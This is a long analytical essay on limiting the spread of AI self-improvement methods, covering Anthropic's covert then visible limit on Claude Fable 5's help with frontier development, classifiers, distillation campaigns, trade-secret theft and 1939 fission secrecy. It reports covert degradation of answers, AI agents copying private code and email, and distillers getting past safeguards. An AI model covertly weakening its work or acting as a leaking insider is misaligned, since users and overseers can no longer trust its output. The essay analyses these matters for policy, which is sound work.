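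Knowing the pace could also make developers race harder. In the 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, disaster becomes more likely as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. OpenAI accepts that its figures show competitors more clearly where it stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent. Taking that risk is reasonable if the figures lead to an agreement, but OpenAI announced none in its post, as Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) makes clear.

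Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. The difference is real but easy to exaggerate, because METR's report also disclosed the speed of progress without the methods behind it, and the numbers changed people's minds. Based only on the scores for released models, one could argue that Anthropic's rate of progress had hardly changed apart from one jump. The scores for unreleased models made that much harder to believe. Thezvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a METR researcher, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Greenblatt later said he had been seriously wrong.

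Anthropic mostly withheld the explanation for its speed, which is harder to publish safely. Outsiders need some of that explanation to predict what will happen next, because a speedup from hiring more people might level off, while one from AI could reinforce itself. A developer can outline the explanation without revealing much about its techniques. METR gave such an outline when it attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. OpenAI similarly attributed its faster pretraining in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation.

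But to check a claim that 80% of a speedup came from AI, an outsider would want to see which changes produced which gains, and a list of those changes would reveal much of the method. OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track their progress towards self-improvement publicly, but it said in September that it would balance its own openness against the need to protect security and proprietary information.

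## Limiting the help that AI models give with AI development

A company can keep its research papers private and still sell much of the skill behind them, through a model that can write training code, repair failed runs and suggest experiments for any customer. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, could handle the engineering in the research experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. A policy that restricts methods therefore has to deal with both what companies publish and what their models will do for users.

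### Terms, classifiers and responses

The simplest limit is a rule in the terms of use. Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. But such a rule mostly restrains people who are willing to obey it, and the company can act only after it discovers a violation.

A company can enforce the rule automatically with a classifier that flags requests in a restricted area. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, its classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't write can cause a flag. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* distinguishes requests blocked by a classifier from requests the model itself declines.

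The company also has to decide what happens after a flag.

| Response | What the user gets | Does the user know? | Cost of a mistaken flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | Yes | Lost time, but the user can complain or go elsewhere |
| Weaker model | An answer from a less capable model | Yes, if the company labels it | A somewhat worse answer |
| Reduced quality | A deliberately weakened answer from the same model | Not if the company hides it | The user may rely on a bad answer |

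### The hidden limit in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use, but it has more safeguards. When classifiers flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation (training another model on Claude's outputs), Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic described these three safeguards in its launch announcement.

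Anthropic described a fourth safeguard only in the 319-page system card. It covered the development of frontier language models, and Anthropic's examples were pretraining pipelines, the infrastructure for training across many machines, and the design of chips for machine learning. Fable 5 would still answer such requests, but Anthropic would make it less effective without telling the user. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the original wording.

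Anthropic named three ways of limiting a model's help with AI development. It could alter the user's prompt, steer the model by adjusting its internal activity as it ran, or use a version with a small amount of extra training. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. According to the passage that thezvi quotes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic expected little other change in the model's behaviour and expected Claude to "still respond helpfully to user requests".

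Anthropic says in its *System Card* (2026) that it is concerned about speeding up AI development overall, though it is uncertain how severe the risk is. It is particularly concerned about helping other developers build systems as risky as its own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It adds that a technical limit avoids speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

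This is closer to the full case for restriction than Sam McCandlish's later defence of the redactions in METR's report, because it refers to other developers' safeguards as well as their speed. But the classifier screened for certain kinds of work, and nothing in Anthropic's description exempted developers whose safeguards were at least as good as its own. The limit therefore could not keep help from careless developers without also keeping it from careful ones.

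It's also unclear how much dangerous help there was to withhold. In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its research scientists and engineers. The company had seen no sustained doubling of its own progress that it could attribute to AI. A smaller speedup could still matter, especially to a developer with less expertise, but Anthropic didn't estimate how much Fable 5 would help such a developer.

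### The protest and the reversal

Researchers began to object within hours. In Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions*, Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who also worked on the Kirgis experiment, spoke of "uniform disdain". Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the critics included AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

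Some critics thought Anthropic should not restrict AI research at all. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI proposed reversing the restriction, so that the company with the best model would stop using it for frontier development while everyone else kept access. Others objected mainly to the secrecy. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Thezvi thinks Anthropic had legitimate reasons, even if some were commercial, to keep competitors from using Fable 5 to build frontier models, but he calls hiding the limit a serious mistake.

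Anthropic kept the restriction but agreed to make it visible. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that late on 10 June, the company announced it would visibly switch flagged users to Opus 4.8. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Goldman, and apologised. The next day, Anthropic revised the system card. Flagged requests in its apps would now go to the latest Opus model, with a notice. Programmers who connect their own software to Claude would get a refusal with the reason, and could arrange for another model to answer.

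### What later models restrict

Anthropic kept the limit after the protest. It released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and the introduction and summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) mention only biology and cybersecurity as examples of the areas covered by extra safeguards. But Anthropic's help page, updated since then, also lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" for both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The page's examples of these tasks are now training infrastructure, chip design, and low-level code for certain non-standard chips. They no longer include pretraining pipelines, although Anthropic doesn't say whether it has stopped restricting that work.

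Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers, lists a refusal category for requests that could help develop competing models, and warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. The guide covers Fable and newer Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models, but doesn't specify which of them use this category. Users can usually get an answer by sending the same request to another Claude model.

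Anthropic also charges for requests that this classifier blocks before the model has written anything. It says the charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Because each failed attempt costs money, the charge restores a little of the protection that Anthropic gave up when it made the limit visible. Honest users also pay when their requests are flagged by mistake, though Anthropic says it charges only in categories where it has measured few such mistakes.

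It is harder to establish whether OpenAI and Google have similar limits. Understanding AI wrote in June that Fable 5's safety filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model, even after the reversal. Kirgis and colleagues could test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on open-ended AI research, but Anthropic's limits kept them from testing its strongest model. This is some evidence that OpenAI's model had no comparably broad limit at the time, but the task was not frontier training, so the model may still have had a narrower limit. Users also might not notice a hidden limit, and they learned of Anthropic's because the company had disclosed it.

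### Hidden and visible limits

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limit, which was partly technical. People can probe a visible safeguard because they can see from a notice whether each attempt worked, so the safeguard has to be robust, and that takes time. A hidden safeguard gives them less to learn from, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives.

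A robust classifier often has to flag requests near the restricted area as well as those inside it, so it makes more mistakes. Suppose that 200 of every million requests are for frontier development. A narrow classifier that catches 180 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the others makes about 280 flags, close to Anthropic's estimate of 0.03% of traffic. Just over a third of those flags are mistakes. A broader classifier that wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others makes about 1,000 mistakes. Even if it caught all 200 real cases, five in six of its flags would be wrong. These figures are illustrative, but Anthropic did warn after the reversal that users might see more false positives.

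A hidden mistake does more damage than a visible one, however. Suppose a safety researcher has an idea for reducing deception in a model and asks Fable 5 to write the training code. Half of such ideas are good. The code shows that a good idea works 90% of the time, and never makes a bad idea look good. If the experiment fails, there is about a 9% chance that the idea was good after all:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

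Now suppose a hidden limit weakens the code, so that experiments show a good idea to be good only half the time. After a failed experiment, the chance that the idea was good is 33%. The researcher, unaware of the limit, still believes the chance is 9% and may well abandon a good idea. If the limit were visible, the researcher would know to distrust the result or use another model.

The doubt also affects people whose requests were never flagged. Anthropic expected to affect only about three requests in 10,000, but it had told every AI researcher that it would deliberately make some answers worse, without saying which. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the best model in the world in his own field. He asked why Anthropic hadn't used a classifier that openly sends AI research requests to a weaker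 model, as it did for biology. After Anthropic adopted that approach, he said the change addressed a key concern but did not fully restore trust.

Secrecy also makes it harder to correct the classifier. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and says their reports help it narrow the safeguards, but users can't report a flag they can't see. Anthropic could review flagged requests itself, but reviewers often couldn't tell from a few lines of training code whether the project is a competing product or a safety experiment.

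Hidden limits also resemble the behaviour that safety researchers are trying to detect. In the Fable 5 system card, Anthropic assesses the danger that a misaligned model might undermine research at other AI developers. If Fable 5 gave another developer subtly poor training code, that developer would have to ask whether the model was misaligned or Anthropic had weakened the answer on purpose. Outside evaluators would face a similar difficulty, since a low score on AI research might reflect the limit rather than the model's ability. Such scores are among the few ways outsiders can judge how close a company is to self-improving AI.

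Hiding a limit is easiest to justify when a single successful request could be disastrous. That is more plausible for biological weapons than for AI development, where a developer would normally need help repeatedly. Yet Anthropic used visible limits for biological weapons and a hidden one for AI development. The hidden limit was probably harder to defeat. But large competitors can test models systematically, so they are best able to notice degraded answers, and the secrecy would have misled small research groups more than the rivals Anthropic was worried about. For AI development, the visible limit seems clearly better, even with more false positives.

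### When safety research looks like frontier development

A limit can block safety researchers even if it is visible. Anthropic says its classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI research. But safety researchers often have to build or retrain a model to find out how it goes wrong, and they can use much of the same code as someone who wants to make the model more capable.

| Safety question | Work it may require | Restricted work it resembles |
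|---|---|---|
| Is a model safer if it never sees dangerous material? | Filtering a large dataset and training a model on what remains | Building a pretraining pipeline |
| When does a model learn to cheat? | Repeatedly training models on tasks with faulty scoring | Building training infrastructure |
| What happens inside a large model when it deceives someone? | Running and altering the model across many chips | Writing distributed systems code |
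| Can AI agents improve AI by themselves? | Asking agents to do AI research | Frontier development itself |

The last row has already caused difficulty in practice, since Kirgis and colleagues could only guess how Anthropic's strongest model would have done.

Fable 5's other filters were too broad at launch. Understanding AI asked the model "What is protein?" and was downgraded to Opus 4.8. An immunologist told Mint that Fable 5 had refused every query he tried, and he suspected this was because his chat history included biology. Users also complained that the model blocked them from analysing its own published system information. Most of these mistakes probably came from the biology filter, which Anthropic had deliberately made broad, so they are weak evidence of the error rate of the filter for AI development. But they show that Anthropic was willing to release a filter that made obvious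 mistakes.

By September, Anthropic said that the AI development filter was among those with the fewest false positives. It gave no figure, and an average over all users could hide a serious problem for a small group. Suppose the filter wrongly flags 100 of every million requests, and half of those mistakes affect safety researchers, who make 1,000 of the million requests. The error rate is 0.01% overall but 5% for safety researchers. A safety researcher who makes 50 requests in a week would expect two or three mistaken flags.

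Anthropic could reduce these mistakes by exempting researchers whose work it has checked. It has or is preparing such programmes for biology and cybersecurity, but neither the Fable 5.1 system card's introduction nor the help page mentions one for AI safety. An exemption would help groups like Kirgis and colleagues, but it would also let Anthropic decide which of its critics and potential competitors count as safety researchers, giving more power to a company that already controls the model.

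### Who the limit stops

Most of the work that Anthropic restricts is useful mainly to organisations with a lot of hardware. Someone without a large cluster has little use for infrastructure that trains a model across thousands of chips, and few small groups design chips. So the limit, like the redactions in METR's report, seems likely to affect well-funded rivals more than the inexperienced outsiders described in the case for restriction. Those rivals have their own models and engineers, so they can probably do most of the work without Claude.

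A small group could also attempt self-improvement by building agents that rewrite the software around an existing model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. None of Anthropic's examples covers that work. If its classifier is as narrow as the company says, it would probably miss some of the attempts most feasible for small outsiders. Anthropic could widen the classifier, but agents that improve code are now an ordinary product, and flagging them would interrupt many harmless projects.

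The fallback also withholds only part of the help. An Anthropic executive told Goldman that Fable 5 scored 10 to 20 points higher than Opus 4.8 and other frontier models. That is a large improvement, but Opus 4.8 can still do much of the engineering for a developer who already has a detailed method. The limit hinders a developer more if they still have to work out what to try, provided Fable 5 is much better at that than Opus 4.8.

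Developers can also switch to another company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, or to an open-weight one. They then lose only the difference in capability between that model and Fable. One company's limit therefore works best while its model is far ahead and becomes less effective as other companies catch up, unless they adopt the same limit.

The effect of switching on *a*, an outsider's chance of making a capable attempt, is easy to estimate for a simple case. Suppose losing the best model's help would reduce *a* by a fraction *h*, and a share *s* of outsiders find an equally good substitute. The average chance becomes

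*a* × (1 − *h* × (1 − *s*))

If *a* starts at 10%, *h* is a half and nobody finds a substitute, *a* falls to 5%. In the earlier example with 5% experts, the overall risk would drop from 46% to 33%. If 80% of outsiders find a substitute, *a* falls only to 9% and the overall risk falls only to 43%. The true *h* could be much smaller than a half, because Opus 4.8 still helps the people the classifier flags.

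The limit could even raise *a* indirectly. Lambert wrote that Anthropic's actions had motivated his peers to build open models, since they wanted AI they could trust and modify. If the protest leads to better open-weight models, outsiders will have a substitute that no company can restrict. A week of protest probably didn't change much, and many of these researchers were already committed to open models. But if a company repeatedly tightened its limits, its users would have more reason to support alternatives.

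### What would have to be measured

Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect 0.03% of traffic, but this figure doesn't measure the limit's benefit. A classifier could flag that share of requests without stopping anyone dangerous. To estimate the benefit, researchers would need to know how often the classifier catches real frontier development, how much the weaker model slows that work, and what flagged developers do next.

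The slowdown is the easiest of these to test. Researchers could give teams of similar skill the same restricted task in a secure environment and randomly assign each team Fable without the limit, the fallback model, a competitor's model or the best open-weight model. If teams with the fallback took twice as long as teams with unrestricted Fable, the limit would be withholding valuable help. If teams with a competitor's model finished as quickly as those with unrestricted Fable, the limit would mostly move customers to the competitor. The test should include inexperienced teams, because they may most need the help that experts can do without.

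Anthropic can see whether flagged organisations stop using Claude, but not whether they abandon their projects or continue them elsewhere. To find out, several AI companies would have to compare records under an independent investigator while protecting their customers' privacy. Those records would still not cover work done with open-weight models.

Now that the limit is visible, outsiders can estimate its false positive rate without access to Anthropic's data. Safety researchers could collect a varied set of real requests from their work, send each to Fable and count the flags. If 300 independent requests produced no flags, the true false positive rate for that kind of work would very probably be below 1%. If they produced 15, the best estimate would be 5%, and Anthropic would have 15 specific mistakes to correct.

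## Theft, staff movement and copying from model outputs

A company's methods can reach outsiders even if it keeps its research private and limits what its models do for users. Researchers can take the methods to new jobs, thieves can copy them, someone can leave a file where outsiders can read it, or a rival can train its own model on the outputs of the company's models. These channels differ in what they leak and in what kind of outsider can use it.

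### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A trained model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes. If its developer limited the traffic leaving the computers that store it to one megabyte per second, a full copy would take about 23 days to get out, which would give security staff a fair chance of noticing. At that rate, a one-page description of a training technique, about three kilobytes, would get out in a few thousandths of a second. An employee could also memorize the technique, which would leave no traffic to detect.

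More people need to know a technique than need to copy the weights. Suppose each employee who knows a secret has an independent 0.1% chance of passing it on each year. By the same arithmetic as in the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one of them does so in a year is about 5% when 50 people know the secret and 39% when 500 do. The leaky restriction in the earlier example had to delay outsiders by 2.8 years on average. If 500 people know the secret, that delay requires each person's yearly chance of passing it on to be at most about 1 in 1,400, even if the secret never leaks in any other way. This calculation overstates how soon small outsiders would get the secret, since many leaks would reach only one rival.

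A company can limit how many people know each secret by telling researchers only what they need for their own work, but then the researchers can't easily build on each other's results. Having many modest techniques also gives the company some protection, because one departing employee or one stolen folder would reveal only some of them.

### Staff who change employer

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei recalls belonging to a group at OpenAI that saw early how predictably models improve with scale, and that left in 2020 to found Anthropic. An idea like that can be stated in a sentence, so staff can take it to a new employer without copying any files.

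Departing staff also take know-how that nobody has written down. A new employer needs a lot of hardware to use it, so it mostly helps other frontier developers and well-funded start-ups. The know-how loses value over time, because year-old methods need several times as much hardware as current ones to get the same result.

Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law slow the spread of methods through staff movement, but they work better for documents than for what employees remember. A company that sues has to identify the secret and show that the other side took it. Showing that is harder when a former employee remembered the idea, because there is no download record.

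Staff movement may be less dangerous than the other channels because people can also bring safety practices with them. A researcher who has watched a model learn to cheat will probably look for cheating in the next job. Hiring that researcher could make a capable attempt at self-improving AI more likely, but it could also make that attempt less likely to end in catastrophe, whereas a stolen training recipe would do little to make an attempt safer.

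### The case of Linwei Ding

The best-documented theft concerns Google. Linwei Ding joined the company as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential details of its AI supercomputers. In May 2022 he began copying files to a personal account and continued for almost a year. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that a 2025 indictment put the number of files at more than 1,000. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine.

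In 2023, while still at Google, Ding founded a company in China called Zhisuan, which proposed to build systems for training large models. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, one of the company's documents mentioned experience with Google's platform of ten thousand AI processors and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department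 has sanctioned his business network (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

When Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions, he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. At sentencing, though, he called it systematic and brazen. If a feeble effort could go on for almost a year, a trained spy could probably do better. The sentence came more than four years after the first upload, and while prosecution may deter the next thief, it can't undo the disclosure of a secret.

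Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see much of the material, and that nobody had shown any commercial use of it, according to Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026). The jury convicted him, but both points matter for an access policy because Google had shared the information widely enough for one engineer to collect it, and a plan to replicate a platform of ten thousand cards is of little use to someone without the cards.

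### Accidents, and agents with inside access

Accidental releases help small outsiders more than any other channel does. If an employee publishes a private folder by mistake, anyone can take it, including people who could never hire a frontier researcher or pay a thief. The folder may also contain working code, which saves a small group more effort than a description would. Checking material before publication and limiting who can access files make such accidents rarer.

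AI agents create new ways for methods to leak. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper from the American research institute RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues point out that agents doing research inside AI companies have insider-level access to the most sensitive code, data and models. An agent can therefore leak what an employee could, and a company may run thousands of agents.

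OpenAI agents took private code from Hugging Face, and another OpenAI agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email. Neither incident is known to have released a method for self-improving AI, but both show that AI agents can act as insiders. The confidentiality agreements and background checks that companies use to manage human insiders don't cover AI agents.

### Training on another model's answers

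In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to predict the answers. The student can acquire a good deal of the teacher's ability this way, especially if the answers include the teacher's step-by-step reasoning. The answers don't show the developer how the teacher was trained.

Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper ones, but Anthropic objects to competitors using false accounts to distil Claude. Anthropic first described such campaigns in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It described larger ones in September, according to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026). The table gives the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to each company.

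| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Reported in February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reported in February 2026 |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reported in February 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | June and July 2026 |
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |

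The campaigns also differed in how easily Anthropic could have spotted them. Alibaba's reached nearly three million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account. Moonshot sent about 300,000 over ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six per account per day. Anthropic says Moonshot's exchanges were real questions from its customers, who thought Moonshot's model was answering. A limit on each account's use would have hindered Alibaba much more than Moonshot.

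Some of this use went beyond copying answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade responses so that it could train its own model on the grades. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Alibaba also used Claude to develop its training infrastructure and to study model architecture. Anthropic limits Fable's help with similar work, but Alibaba's distillation campaign targeted the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. A limit on the newest model doesn't affect a developer who finds an earlier one good enough.

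Anthropic says it linked the February campaigns to particular companies with high confidence, using internet addresses, account data and in some cases reports from other firms. The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made similar accusations in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), saying that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy and has significantly cut the time and money they need to train a frontier model. But Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, and Anthropic has an interest in the question as a competitor and as a supporter of limits on chip exports to China.

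The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much the student models learned. To find out, researchers would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers and compare them. The companies accused of distillation could do this, but they have little reason to publish the results.

### Blocking distillation

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic said that new safeguards had cut the amount of Claude's reasoning that distillers obtained by a factor of 10 to 100 (Reuters, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*). If distillers kept trying at the same rate, the amount they used to collect in three months would take them between two and a half and 25 years.

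That overstates the delay, because distillers can switch to another company's model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's model after Anthropic tightened its defences. The report relies on anonymous sources, and nobody has published technical evidence for it. OpenAI said on 30 September that it had disrupted a campaign involving more than 15,000 users, and linked a central group of them to Moonshot.

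Anthropic expects distillers to keep trying to get around its safeguards and expects to keep adapting in response. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that the company acknowledges it has not yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get around the new safeguards. The 90–99% reduction therefore measures how well they worked against distillers in early autumn, before the distillers had much time to adapt.

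The defences seem to have protected Anthropic's strongest models better than its older ones. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, lists only one case involving Fable or the more restricted Mythos models, a distillation attempt. It includes only notable cases that Anthropic detected, so there may have been others. Z.ai tried to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills, but found the defences too hard to get past and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model.

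Z.ai still ended up with a strong model, GLM-5.3. CNN Chile reports that an American government centre rated it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far, and that Anthropic found its safeguards easy to bypass. A small group that could not run a distillation campaign itself can download GLM-5.3 for free and get much of the same benefit.

### What a thief still lacks

None of these channels delivers everything that an attempt at self-improving AI needs.

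| What the outsider gets | Know-how | Computing power | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A former employee | Yes, in that person's area | No | No |
| Stolen documents or code | Only what staff wrote down | No | Only if the thief copied it too |
| Stolen weights | Some, if the model can explain and do the work | No | Some, since the model can generate it |
| A strong model's answers | Little about how to train such a model | No | Yes, the answers are training data |

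Theft, staff movement and copying from model outputs do not supply computing power. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips, because the student model still has to be trained on the other model's answers, and concludes that chip controls limit both ordinary training and copying. A lack of computing power is therefore a more dependable obstacle than secrecy for a small outsider, but much less of an obstacle for Alibaba or a government.

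A lack of know-how may not hold thieves back for long. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn that attackers who stole a company's critical AI software might build more powerful systems without a talented research workforce, because the stolen AI would do the research. Stolen weights are much more useful to a thief once the model can do research, since they supply some of the skill the thief lacks. Clymer and colleagues add that a stolen system could go on improving after the theft, so the harm might appear only months or years later.

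They recommend that companies be able to protect this software from highly capable attackers, dishonest staff and the AI itself before AI agents reach the point where they could rapidly gain catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year, with little computing power and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. Catastrophic capabilities here are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. "Little" computing power means less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training. Software stolen at that point could therefore be disastrous in the hands of a state but of limited use to a small start-up.

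Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that wider access could strengthen defences against misuse and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. They favour caution at the threshold because they don't know which effect would be larger.

### Security inside the companies

RAND published security levels for AI developers in 2024. Citing that work, Clymer and colleagues wrote in April 2025 that defending against the most capable attackers would take years of effort and measures far beyond those of the leading companies. Companies therefore have to start strengthening security well before they know whether AI will reach the threshold.

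When Anthropic put off training its next model in November 2026, it said it had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside suppliers' software with its own, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It plans to move more research into similar secure environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. Those environments should make files harder to copy, but they can't stop a researcher from remembering an idea.

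Anthropic also said it had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei wrote that this was representative of what AI is finding across the industry. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* reports higher numbers at other companies that used Anthropic's Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities. The figure shows that Anthropic has looked hard, but it is weak evidence of how secure the company is now, because a thief could still use any flaws that remain.

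Anthropic could estimate how many issues remain by having a second team independently search a copy of the old software. If the second team found 1,000 issues and 900 of them were among the original 18,000, the first search probably found about 90% of the total, which would mean there were about 20,000 issues and 2,000 are still unfixed. Two teams using the same AI model would tend to find the same issues, so this method would probably underestimate the number left. An outside assessor would also have to check how serious the remaining issues are, since one serious issue can matter more than a thousand trivial ones.

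Outsiders can't currently verify most of this. Tech Trenches complains in *Same Song, New Ticker* that Anthropic alone decides when its security work is good enough. Anthropic proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that developers describe their security programmes publicly in general terms and share the details with a government agency on request. The agency could then compare companies without publishing details that would help thieves.

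### Who is kept out

Secrecy and better security mostly stop people who would copy a method only if it were easy to find. They slow well-funded rivals less, because these rivals can hire away staff, use thousands of accounts to collect model outputs, and buy hardware. States can do all of this and also send spies. The safety benefit of restricting access depends on which of these outsiders would otherwise have made a capable attempt at building self-improving AI.

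Suppose four of the 20 outsiders in the earlier example are well funded and each have a 30% chance of making a capable attempt, while the other 16 each have a 5% chance. The average chance is still 10%, and the overall risk is still 46% if the other figures are unchanged. A restriction that stopped only the other 16 outsiders would lower the risk to 36%. One that stopped only the four well-funded outsiders would lower it to 31%, even though it would exclude a quarter as many developers.

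The case for restriction concerns developers who could build self-improving AI but are worse than the experts at controlling it. Most casual imitators couldn't build it. Some of the companies accused of distillation may fit this description better, judging by DeepSeek's failing grade from the Future of Life Institute. The grade is only indirect evidence, and companies that train such strong models are hardly beginners. But if they are the developers the policy is meant to hold back, it is least effective against its main targets.

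Secrecy may still protect a developer's methods better than its models' abilities, because distillation copies what a model can do but doesn't reveal how the developer trained it. To get the methods, rivals would have to hire people who know them, steal the information or work them out independently.

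## Independent rediscovery and the length of the delay

Even if nobody leaks a method, other researchers may find it for themselves, so secrecy may only delay its spread. The longest record of this comes from nuclear weapons, which physicists tried to keep secret from the start. The record of AI developers copying each other is much shorter, but its dates are more exact.

### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

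In January 1939, physicists learned that neutrons can split uranium nuclei. If each split released more neutrons, the result could be a chain reaction and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, wrote to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot on 2 February. As Szilard recalls in *The Intellectual Migration*, he proposed that physicists in England, France and America discuss the subject privately, and publish nothing if splitting uranium did release more neutrons.

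By mid-March, Joliot's group in Paris and a group at Columbia University in New York had independently found the neutrons, and the French published first. Szilard's friends then proposed a more detailed plan. Authors would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts. Leading British physicists supported the plan, and Niels Bohr went along with it, though he doubted it would work.

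The French refused. Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that they found it hard to believe every laboratory would comply, and feared losing credit and funding to those that didn't. They also thought copies would reach Germany anyway, and a mistaken press release had persuaded them that an American group had already announced the main result. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official history, instead blames a letter that one American group had sent to a journal before everyone had joined. In both accounts, the plan failed because one party believed another had already broken it.

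On 22 April 1939, a French team published an estimate of how many neutrons a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and official research programmes followed.

In 1940, Szilard had more success in keeping individual results secret. At Columbia, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. Fermi thought it absurd to keep this secret, but a senior colleague asked him to. Later that year, German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

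That is a conjecture, but it shows that withholding a result helps most when others have made a mistake and don't know it. The German scientists had no reason to keep looking, and a bare announcement that carbon works would probably have been enough to correct them.

Another secret didn't last as long. In late May 1940, Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to withhold a paper that predicted how a reactor could make the element later named plutonium. On 15 June, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of the process because they had not noticed its connection to fission. By 28 December, according to Smyth, the British physicist John Cockcroft was suggesting that plutonium was worth investigating. The Berkeley paper may have helped him, as may the information that Britain and the United States had begun to share. Even so, withholding Turner's paper kept the idea from the British for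 seven months at most.

Protests about the Berkeley paper helped create a voluntary censorship committee, which persuaded American journals to hold back sensitive papers. This worked very well without any government order. The main change since 1939 was the war. Ernest Lawrence, who led the Berkeley laboratory, wrote that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Joint secrecy became possible once nearly everyone involved could see the danger, but by then the most important early results had been in print for over a year.

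### A bomb from public sources

Much of the secrecy ended with the war. The US government published Smyth's history in 1945, and APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement that the army wanted to make useful wartime research generally available. By the 1960s, American officials wondered how far a country could get with public information alone.

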